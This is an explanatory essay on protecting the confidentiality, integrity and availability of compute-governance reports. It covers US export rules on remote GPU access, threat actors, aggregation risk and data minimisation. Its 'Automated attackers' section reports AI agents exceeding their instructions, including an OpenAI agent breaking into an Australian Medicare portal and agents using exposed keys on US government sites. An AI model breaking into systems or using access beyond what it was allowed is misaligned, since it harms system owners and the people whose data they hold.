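# Information security in compute governance: what regulators should learn and how to protect it

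## What compute rules require companies to disclose

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing power, or compute. Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. A compute regime is a set of rules that control or monitor those chips, the data centres or the largest computing jobs. It works only if companies tell a government things it cannot easily see for itself, such as who bought the chips, where they went and who rents time on them. Any such disclosure is a compute report. Information security for compute reports means keeping them confidential, accurate and available to the officials who need them.

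*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard argument for regulating chips rather than data or software. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they hold so many chips and use so much electricity. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once it has spread. Officials can count chips and estimate how much computation they perform. A handful of companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so a rule that binds a few firms covers most of the market. The paper acknowledges that compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given result. Compute rules will therefore gather information about many firms whose work endangers nobody.

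The rules use two units. Total FLOP measures a training run by the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, it performs. Total processing performance (TPP), the unit in US export rules, measures hardware. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula for TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, counting each multiply-and-add as two, so its TPP is 1,979 times 8, or 15,832.

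No single company holds the whole picture of who is computing what.

| Company | What its own records show |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Design and performance of each product, production volumes, first buyers |
| Exporter or server seller | Parties to each sale, quantity, destination, date |
| Data centre operator | The site, the chips in it, power use, network links, tenants |
| Cloud provider | Customer accounts, payments, capacity rented by each customer |
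| AI developer | Training runs, total FLOP, model design, test results |

A chip exporter can usually identify the data center where its chips are installed, but not the customers who use them. A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how many hours of computing they used, but may not know what models they trained. Large technology companies have several of these roles, so a report from one of them reveals more than the same form filled in by a reseller.

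### The US rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a company in China that could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips could rent time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, targeted this practice with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November 2026 as the effective date and 19 January 2027 as the comment deadline. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order on terminology.

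The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, as do other law firms' summaries. The National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks with 72 chips each. The threshold is low compared with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the bureau never enforced and has now rescinded. That rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The total includes all "linked data centers" that share work as one system, so operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting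 capacity among them.

The licence requirement leads to a good deal of reporting, though it is not itself a reporting duty, because a seller has to find out who the data centre serves before it can know whether it needs a licence. According to the rule's explanatory note, the exporter "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. If the data centre declines or cannot answer, the exporter is presumed to have known of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. A chip seller therefore receives records about a cloud provider's customers and keeps them in case the bureau asks. Much of the sensitive material the rule generates will be held in company files, outside whatever protection the government gives its own.

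These checks are broader than the licence trigger, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places, which on its face includes shareholdings that would not make a Chinese company the ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated reason is that companies could otherwise restructure or spin off a subsidiary to escape the rules. That concern is fair, but exporters will have to collect ownership details on customers who turn out not to need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) conflates the two tests, describing the licence requirement itself as covering entities "owned or controlled" by persons in those countries. The bureau's text does not support that reading.

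Exporters also have to check whom their customers work with. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble as saying that the rule covers a customer from an unlisted country if it trains models for a listed company, takes part in training them or supplies them. To rule this out, a cloud provider has to learn about its customers' business relationships, and a cautious one will ask what they are building. The checks continue after delivery, because a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the centre later starts to serve listed companies above the threshold, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original import. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group across linked sites. To do this, most operators would need a fairly complete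 record of who uses how much.

Regular filings with the government come from another part of the rule. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. (Holland & Knight add the United Arab Emirates; the Bureau of Industry and Security's own summary names only the five.) Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, on condition that the supplier reports each month. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report must give:

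- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, the quantity and the transaction date

The monthly report is due by the first business day of the following month, so a shipment on Monday 30 November 2026 had to be reported by the next day. Because the exemption is for American recipients, the reports will mostly describe American companies. A year of them would form a dated record of how fast US cloud firms are expanding in five countries, and with which chips.

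The last disclosure is required for an exemption covering compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. Software that generates new text, images or code does not qualify. To use the exemption, the supplier files an online submission that, according to Katten, names the customer, states the aggregate TPP provided and describes the checks performed. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting a large cluster abroad if its supplier tells the US government who it is and how much it rents. It is unclear whether this disclosure is enough for services already running. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence, then says the requirement will not apply to recommender systems. Katten points to another passage in the preamble that lets operators serving such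 systems continue for 90 days but requires a licence after that. Katten recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

The summaries also disagree on smaller points. Katten lists 24 embargoed countries, while the National Law Review lists 22. An exporter that screened customers against the shorter list might miss companies from two countries, so exporters need to check the official list.

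How long these duties will last in their present form is uncertain. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau had said in a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations. WilmerHale note that the bureau had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed, and that its power to impose these duties without a new statute is therefore open to doubt. The bureau nonetheless maintains that a 2023 control already covered data centres where a listed company uses more than half the compute. Morrison Foerster call its claims about such past arrangements "contestable". The bureau invites companies that broke the control to disclose this voluntarily, which would give it a dated account of their violations.

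The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. As the National Law Review explains, a chip that stays in the country has not been exported, so renting it out triggers no requirements. An earlier set of US measures would have covered domestic computing.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters. Developers were to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). Cluster owners were to report the existence, location and total computing power of clusters with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. That peak corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, more than a hundred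 times the hardware that triggers the 2026 rule. The 2026 rule covers far smaller installations because it is meant to identify a certain kind of customer, while the order was meant to identify a few giant installations.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation to make the reporting regular. US companies that had passed a threshold, or planned to within six months, would have notified the bureau every quarter. The bureau would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer, and could have asked for clarification on a shorter deadline. The questions would have covered training activities, safety test results, who owned and possessed the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the physical and cyber protections around the weights. Details of those protections are probably the most dangerous disclosure in this field to store, because a spy who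 obtained them would have had a description of the defences at each leading American developer.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposal never took effect. It is still the fullest model of a compute regime in which officials question developers directly. Its two-stage design has some security advantage, because developers first submit a short notice and provide sensitive details only when an official has a reason to ask for them. Open-ended follow-up weakens that advantage, since neither side can know beforehand how much information the bureau will eventually hold.

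### The European Union and Malaysia

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers can forecast the total with a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Developers settle both numbers before training begins, so they may have to notify the Commission while the model is still secret. The provider must show that the model meets the threshold but does not have to disclose where the chips are or who owns them.

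The European and American thresholds cover different activities. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. A Chinese company could rent enough hardware to trigger the US licence requirement without ever training a model that it would have to report to the EU, and a developer could cross the European threshold on its own American chips without notifying the US government.

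Malaysia may add a third kind of disclosure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose GPU imports and power use. The article relies on the outlet's own earlier report and cites no law, form or starting date, so this is an announced intention, not yet a duty. Disclosing both would let a regulator check one figure against the other. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about one megawatt before cooling, so a regulator could ask an operator that declared 95 servers but used ten megawatts to explain the difference.

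### Protecting what the rules collect

Sastry and colleagues foresaw that compute governance could expose private and commercial information. They proposed tailoring disclosures narrowly, sending them through secure channels, and limiting who has access, but left the details outside their paper. The November 2026 rule follows this advice only in part. Its monthly report is fairly narrow, covering shipments but not what anyone computes. The customer checks are broader, because "sufficient information" sets no upper limit, and an exporter facing a presumption of guilty knowledge has a strong incentive to ask for more than it needs.

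Security specialists divide information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when a competitor reads a monthly report and learns that a cloud company has just received 20,000 chips in Brazil. Statutes restrict what US agencies may release, but a clerical error as small as misnaming a file can still make confidential information public. Under the bureau's instructions for commenting on its own rule, a file whose name begins with neither "BC", for business confidential, nor "P" is treated as public and posted online.

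Integrity means that nobody has altered the record without authority. If a supplier's file shows a Chinese-owned customer with access to 12.4 million TPP, changing one digit to make it 11.4 million would put the customer below the licence threshold without leaking any secret. An unaltered record can still be false if the supplier lied, and catching the lie takes outside evidence, such as electricity bills or, in some proposals, a check on the chip's location.

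Availability means that people can use the system when they need it. An official deciding whether to license a shipment to a Thai data centre needs to read the operator's earlier filings that week, and can't if ransomware has locked them. Exporters also depend on the system, because their exemption for American customers holds only if the monthly report reaches the bureau. An outage on the first business day of the month could leave an otherwise lawful shipment without its legal basis.

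## Who could misuse compute reports, and what they would learn

In a threat assessment, analysts work out which data an organisation holds, what an outsider could infer from each item, who would want it and what harm they could do with it. Starting with the data keeps the exercise manageable. A regulator that starts by listing adversaries will think of dozens, and will usually end up protecting its most sensitive data no better than its trivial data.

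Governments have collected, or proposed to collect, these kinds of data about compute:

- the location of data centres and their power use
- the model, quantity and shipment date of chips
- customers, their owners and the capacity each one rents
- the total FLOP and timing of training runs
- safety test results and the protections around model weights

A thief who copied a regulator's whole archive would learn who is building large AI systems, where, how fast and for whom. The thief would not get a working model, because none of the rules described so far requires companies to hand over model weights.

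Even routine business records reveal some of this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model to answer users) with the billing and basic technical data they already have. Providers could also use this data to measure how much compute a job consumed. The paper describes this information as non-confidential, which may be fair for a single invoice, but a year of invoices would show a rival when a developer began its next big training run. Leaked billing records would not reveal more detailed facts, such as the type of training data, because providers can't learn those without access to the customer's code and data.

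### How harmless figures combine

Aggregation risk is the danger that items harmless on their own reveal a secret when combined. Training compute is a good example because its parts obey a simple formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100 per cent, partly because chips wait for data from one another and stand idle while engineers deal with failures. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, half its eight-bit rate, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds:

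100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

That is more than three times the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 and 34 times the European one.

Anyone who knows all but one of these quantities can calculate the last. Suppose a regulator asks the developer for total FLOP, to see whether the run passed a threshold, and asks the cloud provider for chip-hours, which appear on its bills. The developer reports 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the provider reports 240 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 100 days. At peak speed, those chips would have performed about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Dividing the developer's figure by this maximum gives its utilisation, 40 per cent, which neither company reported.

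A firm may well regard that percentage as a trade secret. If its engineers raised utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent, the same run would take 80 days instead of 100 and save 48 million chip-hours. Sastry and colleagues priced an H100 at about $5.60 an hour in early 2024, so the saving would be roughly $270 million. Disclosure would do real but limited harm, because a competitor that learned the figure would know how far ahead or behind it was but would still have to work out the engineering for itself.

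Knowing the utilisation figure also makes cost estimates more accurate. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaked compute totals could help competitors and rival states judge how much they would need to invest to replicate a model. They assumed 30 per cent utilisation in their own costing. An outsider who knew only the total FLOP and made the same assumption would estimate that this run took 320 million chip-hours and cost $1.8 billion. It actually took 240 million chip-hours and cost $1.3 billion. Rental prices change, but the outsider would overestimate the cost by a third at any price.

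Another combination reveals how much data the developer trained on. The approximation for forecasting total FLOP, six times parameters times tokens, can also be used to estimate the number of tokens. If a safety report mentions that the model has a trillion parameters, a reader who also has the compute total can divide 3.4 × 10^26 by six trillion to get about 57 trillion tokens. Two offices could each hold one of the figures and see no reason to restrict it.

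Deleting a customer's entry from a record may not hide how many chips it uses, because readers can work out the number by subtraction. Suppose a site is publicly known to hold about 100,000 chips, and a leaked file lists three of its four tenants with 20,000, 15,000 and 5,000 chips. The fourth must have about 60,000. If a press release has already named that tenant as the site's main customer, readers can also identify it.

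### What outsiders can already see

A leak does harm only to the extent that it adds to what people already know. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes estimates of the size of large data centres, based on satellite images and public documents such as permits. The 100,000 H100s in the example would draw about 130 megawatts before cooling, so the site would need large buildings, a high-capacity grid connection and extensive outdoor cooling equipment. A foreign government with its own satellites would therefore gain little from a leaked address.

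The example also shows which missing facts matter most. Suppose outsiders can estimate the number of chips to within 25 per cent, and guess that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent and that the run lasted between 60 and 150 days. Multiplying the low values gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and multiplying the high values gives 8.0 × 10^26, a sevenfold range. Leaking the exact chip count would narrow the range to about fourfold, while leaking the start and end dates would narrow it to less than threefold. These ranges are illustrative, but learning the dates will narrow the estimate more than learning the chip count whenever outsiders are less sure of the dates.

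A regulator should therefore put less effort into hiding the existence and rough size of a giant site than into protecting training schedules and customer lists, which satellites cannot photograph. But satellite analysts can miss smaller sites and cannot easily tell which chips are inside a building. An official figure also settles disputes that an estimate leaves open. Sastry and colleagues note that government data centres, especially military ones, may be particularly sensitive to disclosure, so a regulator should not assume that their details are harmless because a commercial site of the same size is well known.

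### Who would want the reports

Foreign intelligence services have the broadest interest. They would like to know how much compute the leading developers control and when the next large training run will finish, since both affect how quickly their own country must respond. They would also be interested in customer checks. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters hold records of who owns a data centre's customers, and the National Law Review notes that the rule also covers computing power obtained through an intermediary. A Chinese service that read those records would learn which front companies the Americans had identified and, by elimination, which they had missed. It could then shift its business to the companies they had missed, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

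Export permit applications contain much the same information as compute reports: the product, quantity, buyer and destination. Attackers recently got into the portal where Canadian companies apply for these permits. In Head Topics' *Canada contained AI-enabled cyberattack on NEXCOL export portal, 4,600 affected*, Al Vigier, who runs an AI company with military contracts, said that for a defence firm the records amount to "your entire product line and customer list all in one place". The unnamed head of a robotics company said that in aggregate they could give a foreign service a fairly detailed picture of Canada's emerging defence industry, including undisclosed capabilities. Both were describing what the portal holds, and Vigier's company had received no notice that it was affected. Officials have not described the types of data involved, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Canada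 Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System* (2026).

Vigier also expected a second round of attacks. A criminal with a company's application number, its customer's name and a description of the goods can write an email that the recipient will very likely open. Compute reports would be just as useful for this. A message to a cloud provider that correctly quotes last month's shipment of 4,096 chips will look like it came from the supplier or the regulator, so even a dull filing can help someone break into a better-defended company.

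Competitors want customer lists and expansion plans. A cloud provider that knew its rival's largest tenants could offer them a better deal just before their contracts ran out. An AI developer would look for the timing and scale of another developer's next model. Sastry and colleagues point out that regulators may ask for details that AI companies share with only a select group of their own staff. A file that perhaps 20 people at a company can open then becomes available to officials, contractors and system administrators outside it. They also warn that leaks could intensify racing between developers, because a company that discovers its rival is further ahead may cut corners to catch up. But leaks could also reveal that a rival is behind, so the effect on racing is less certain than the commercial loss.

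Securities traders could profit from compute reports only until the information becomes public. The monthly chip-shipment reports often reach the Bureau of Industry and Security long before the companies publish quarterly results. If three months of reports showed 60,000 chips where investors expected 40,000, the seller would have $600 million of revenue that investors did not expect, assuming $30,000 a chip. That might barely move the largest chip maker's share price, but a server manufacturer's could jump. Advance news that the bureau was about to refuse a big licence would be worth at least as much. These records therefore need their strongest protection for the weeks or months before the results or decision are announced, rather than for decades.

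A saboteur would want to know a site's physical details. The address of a large site is usually public, but its dependence on one substation, the layout of its cooling system and the guards' routines are not. Cloud providers release little about the location, capacity and operation of their large data centres and spend heavily on protecting them, and Sastry and colleagues caution that regulators' demands could open new ways to attack them. Knowing when a training run is under way would also help a saboteur. Cutting the power during a 100-day run would idle 100,000 chips, wasting 2.4 million chip-hours a day, or about $13 million at the price used above. The run could resume afterwards, because developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, but an enemy government might value the delay more than the financial damage.

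Insiders are dangerous because they can supply any of these buyers. An employee who processes customer checks already has access, and a leak may look like ordinary work in the system's records. Employees of every exporter and data centre operator that keeps a copy could also sell the information.

### Officials as a threat

Officials who are entitled to read compute reports can misuse them without having to steal them, as outsiders would, so encryption and strong passwords don't prevent this kind of misuse. Sastry and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe civil liberties, favour the powerful or entrench authoritarian rule. They argue this mainly from the history of centralised power, not from cases involving compute, so the danger is plausible, but nobody can yet say how common it would be.

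Surveillance is the most familiar worry, since records of what people compute can expose private activities. The usual reply is that compute rules apply to companies, and Sastry and colleagues say that most of the measures they discuss concern corporate developers, not consumers. The American licence threshold partly supports this reply, because renting 758 H100s for a year at $5.60 an hour each would cost about $37 million, more than hobbyists and most universities can afford. But ownership checks can still expose individuals. To find out whether someone in a listed country controls a customer, a data centre may have to identify individual shareholders, and it must ask about customers far below the threshold to rule them out. A government could use the answers to compile a register of private investors with business ties to China.

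Favouritism would be harder to detect. An official who knew that one cloud provider had 40,000 chips waiting for a licence could process a favoured rival's application first, or tell the rival how much capacity was about to reach the market. Sastry and colleagues expect powerful actors, including corporations, to try to use the state for their own ends. Such actors would obviously want advance knowledge of their competitors' plans.

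An official could easily use compute reports to retaliate against a company whose chief executive had criticised a minister. The reports would show which shipment the company most needs on time, and the official could delay it by asking three more rounds of questions, which would look like diligence. Officials could abuse a licensing system this way even without compute reports, but detailed reports let them choose when and where a delay would do the most harm. Regulators therefore need to restrict what officials may do with the data as well as who can see it.

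### Automated attackers

Several incidents in 2026 make it harder to dismiss small competitors and traders as too unskilled to break into a government system, as a threat assessment might have done a few years ago. The best documented incident involves an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it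 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September.

The government did not notice the break-in during the 83 days before the email. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to tell Australia. Albanese's government has since promised a law that would make AI companies report such incidents, as LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* describes, and plans to introduce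 it in 2027.

The agent had no hostile purpose and was looking for an answer on a government website that seemed likely to have it. A request to estimate how many chips a company owns could lead an agent to a compute regulator's portal in the same way. The comparison is limited, because Medicare's portal published statistics and did not store confidential filings. But a regulator that accepts reports online also has a public-facing website, and how hard it is to reach the reports from that website depends on how well the regulator's engineers have separated the two.

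Evidence from the United States is weaker. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education and, in another case, took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The agents appear to have obtained no non-public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that the agents also visited the Census Bureau's website and that OpenAI warned dozens of organisations about its agents' behaviour. Some of the agents had used passwords or access keys that people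 had left exposed online. For a compute regulator, this means that an agent may find and try a forgotten key long before a human attacker finds it.

These agents exceeded their instructions by accident, but criminals and spies also use AI tools deliberately in attacks. Governments have published little proof of how they do so. Canada's chief information officer blamed recent intrusions on attackers "using AI-enabled tools" but did not explain the evidence (Engadget, *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that a November 2026 attack on Britain's benefits department was AI-enabled, but his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

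Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the AI tools gave attackers no ability that ordinary tools lacked. If that is right, regulators do not need to prepare for a new kind of break-in, but they can no longer assume that a file is safe because it would interest few attackers. It may not be worth a month of an expert's time to read one cloud provider's shipment report, but it might be worth letting software try a thousand agencies overnight and deciding afterwards which files to sell.

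### Ranking the data

The table ranks data by how much more harm a leak would cause, given what outsiders already know. It ranks records that a company cannot change, such as its list of past customers, above those that soon go out of date. Two fields stored together should have the same rank as whatever a reader could calculate from them.

| Data field | What a reader would learn | Who would want it most | Sensitivity |
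|---|---|---|---|
| Protections around model weights and sites | How to steal a model or disable a data centre | Intelligence services, saboteurs | Very high until the defences change |
| Customers, their owners and capacity rented | Who depends on whom, and whom to poach or pressure | Intelligence services, competitors, officials | Very high, for years |
| Results of customer checks | Which front companies the regulator has found or missed | Intelligence services, smugglers | Very high while the checks are in use |
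| Training schedule | When a new model is due and when disruption would hurt | Competitors, intelligence services, saboteurs | High until release |
| Total FLOP together with chip-hours | Utilisation and a close estimate of cost | Competitors | High |
| Monthly chip shipments | Sales and expansion before the market knows | Securities traders, competitors | High until results are public, then moderate |
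| Total FLOP alone | Rough scale of investment in a model | Competitors, intelligence services | Moderate |
| Exact power use of a site | Number of chips and how busy they are | Competitors, saboteurs | Moderate |
| Location and rough size of a large commercial site | Little beyond satellite estimates | Saboteurs | Low |
| Peak speed of a chip on general sale | Nothing new | Nobody | None |

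## Choosing what to ask and who should hold the answers

Data minimisation means collecting only the information needed for a stated regulatory decision, so that there is less for a thief to steal from the regulator. Without a stated decision, the principle does little to limit collection, because an official who wants "visibility" into the compute market can justify almost any question. If the official has to decide whether a data centre needs an export licence, they can ask only the questions whose answers would change that decision.

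A regulator can settle each question on a form by working through four steps:

1. State the decision that the answer will inform, and who makes it.
2. Find the least revealing answer that would support that decision.
3. Set the precision of the answer, how often companies must give it and how long they may wait before giving it.
4. Choose who will hold the answer and the records behind it.

For example, the US requires a licence for data centres that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from listed countries. The official needs only a "yes" or "no" on whether those customers together exceed the threshold. If the question covers only the last day of the month, an operator could cut those customers' capacity that morning and restore it the next day. Asking whether they exceeded the threshold at any time in the month prevents this and reveals hardly anything more.

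The regulator needs this answer quickly because a shipment may depend on it. But a regulator that wants shipment figures only to plan next year's inspections could let companies file them after their quarterly results, when the figures are worth much less to traders. In both cases the company can keep the underlying list, and an official can ask for it if the answer is "yes" or there is reason to doubt a "no".

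### How precise an answer needs to be

Information theory measures precision in bits. One bit is what a person learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand, and picking out one of N equally likely values takes log₂ N bits. Suppose developers must report the total FLOP of a training run, which could lie anywhere between 10^24 and 10^28. If the report must be accurate to within 5 per cent, each distinguishable value is 1.05 times the one below it:

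number of values = ln(10^28 ÷ 10^24) ÷ ln(1.05) ≈ 190

log₂(190) ≈ 7.6 bits

Reporting the total in tenfold bands would leave four possible answers, or 2 bits. Reporting only whether it is above or below a threshold gives at most 1 bit.

In the example of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days, outsiders could already estimate the total at between 1.2 × 10^26 and 8.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Both ends of that range fall in the same tenfold band, so outsiders would learn nothing from a leaked band. From a leaked figure accurate to 5 per cent, they could narrow the range to one of about 39 values, gaining more than 5 bits of information.

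Saying whether a data centre exceeds a threshold can reveal a lot when few do. If only one in a hundred exceeds it, a "yes" reveals 6.6 bits, while a "no" reveals almost nothing. Regulators should therefore protect the few "yes" answers almost as carefully as they would exact figures. The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm, since one bit confirming that a regulator suspects a particular front company could do more damage than an exact count of chips.

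Repeated reports reveal much of the information that coarse answers withhold. If a developer states every day whether its current run has passed 10^26 FLOP, then after a year the file shows the date on which the run crossed the threshold, or that it never did. That is one of 366 possibilities, or 8.5 bits, which is more than the single report accurate to 5 per cent reveals. The date also exposes part of the training schedule, which is more sensitive than total compute. Quarterly answers would reduce this to five possibilities, or 2.3 bits.

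Answers to follow-up questions add up in the same way. An official could ask whether the total is above 10^26, then whether it is above 10^27 or 10^25 depending on the reply, and keep halving the range. Eight yes-or-no answers would be enough to reach 5 per cent precision.

Adding random errors to the figures does not always protect them. If a company adds a new random error of about 20 per cent to each of 12 monthly reports on an unchanged cluster, anyone who averages the reports reduces the error to about 6 per cent. Reporting figures in fixed bands avoids this problem, because an unchanged figure falls in the same band every month.

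### A report form for a large cluster

Suppose a data centre holds 20,000 H100s and rents them to 40 customers. Its regulator has to determine whether the operator needs a licence for the customers it serves, whether the chips are still there, whether any customer has trained a model large enough to require safety tests, and whether the site is secure enough to host such a model. The form below is invented and uses 10^26 FLOP as the testing threshold.

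| Subject | Over-broad question | Narrowed question | Who keeps the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Address, floor plan, grid connection and guards' routines | Address | Operator |
| Chips | Serial number and rack position of every chip, each month | Number of each model to the nearest 500, twice a year | Operator |
| Customers | Name, owners and capacity of every customer | Did customers from listed countries together exceed 12 million TPP at any time this month? If so, which customers? | Operator |
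| Training runs | Total FLOP, start date and end date of every job | Did any customer's run pass 10^26 FLOP this quarter? If so, whose? | Operator |
| Power | Hourly readings | Highest monthly average in the past year, to the nearest 5 megawatts | Operator and electricity supplier |
| Security | Full description of physical and cyber protections | Did an approved auditor find that the site meets the required standard, and when? | Operator, with the auditor's report |
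| Expansion | Chips on order and their delivery dates | None | Chip supplier |

For most sites, the narrowed answers would reveal little that is sensitive: an address, 20,000 chips, two answers of "no", 25 megawatts and a passed audit. An analyst with satellite images could already estimate much of this. A thief who stole the over-broad version would have every customer's name and size, the timing of their training runs and a plan of the building.

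The address stays because inspectors need it. The question about expansion goes because none of the four decisions depends on it.

Inspectors still need the serial numbers, even if the regulator does not hold them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. US export filings show cumulative shipments, which may differ from what a site holds today. Overseas data centres that the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved in advance must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

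On the narrowed form, the operator would keep the full list and file a cryptographic commitment to it, a short code that fixes the list's content without revealing it. Inspectors who later see the list can detect any change.

Power use is on the form only as a check on the number of chips. If one megawatt runs 95 eight-chip servers, 20,000 chips draw about 26 megawatts before cooling. A figure rounded to the nearest 5 megawatts would probably still show if a fifth of the chips were missing, but not if a few hundred were. Hourly readings would be little better at catching small losses, and they would show when customers' training runs started and stopped.

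### What cloud providers can check from their own records

A provider can answer the question about training runs without access to its customers' code or data. The checks proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) rely largely on information that providers already need to run their business. The provider establishes who the customer is, looks for signs of fraud and calculates compute use from the chip-hours it bills. Company filings can show who owns the customer and whether its stated line of business fits the amount of compute it wants. According to Heim and colleagues, verifying that a developer had run a particular safety test would require access to code or data.

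A provider can rule out most customers from their bills alone. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak performs about 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching the threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28 million chip-hours. Eight-bit arithmetic is twice as fast and would cut that to 14 million. The provider can therefore rule out every customer who used fewer than 14 million H100-hours. At the early 2024 price of $5.60 an hour, that means every customer who spent less than about $79 million. For the few customers above that level, the provider would have to ask whether a single run passed the threshold.

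Providers already have usage figures, so overseeing customers this way requires no new collection. Egan and Heim argue that it therefore requires no privacy trade-off, but passing the figures to a government exposes them to more staff and more attackers. Their proposal limits this exposure by having providers report only customers who match "high-risk" profiles that the government specifies. The profiles would need as much protection as the results of customer checks.

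### Who should hold the answers

A regulator that holds all the information can compare filings from different companies and act on them quickly. But keeping it in a single archive creates a target for theft, and the regulator's own officials could misuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security would be a worrying place to keep such an archive. Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau as hampered by a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for the 2027 fiscal year would be enough to fix these problems.

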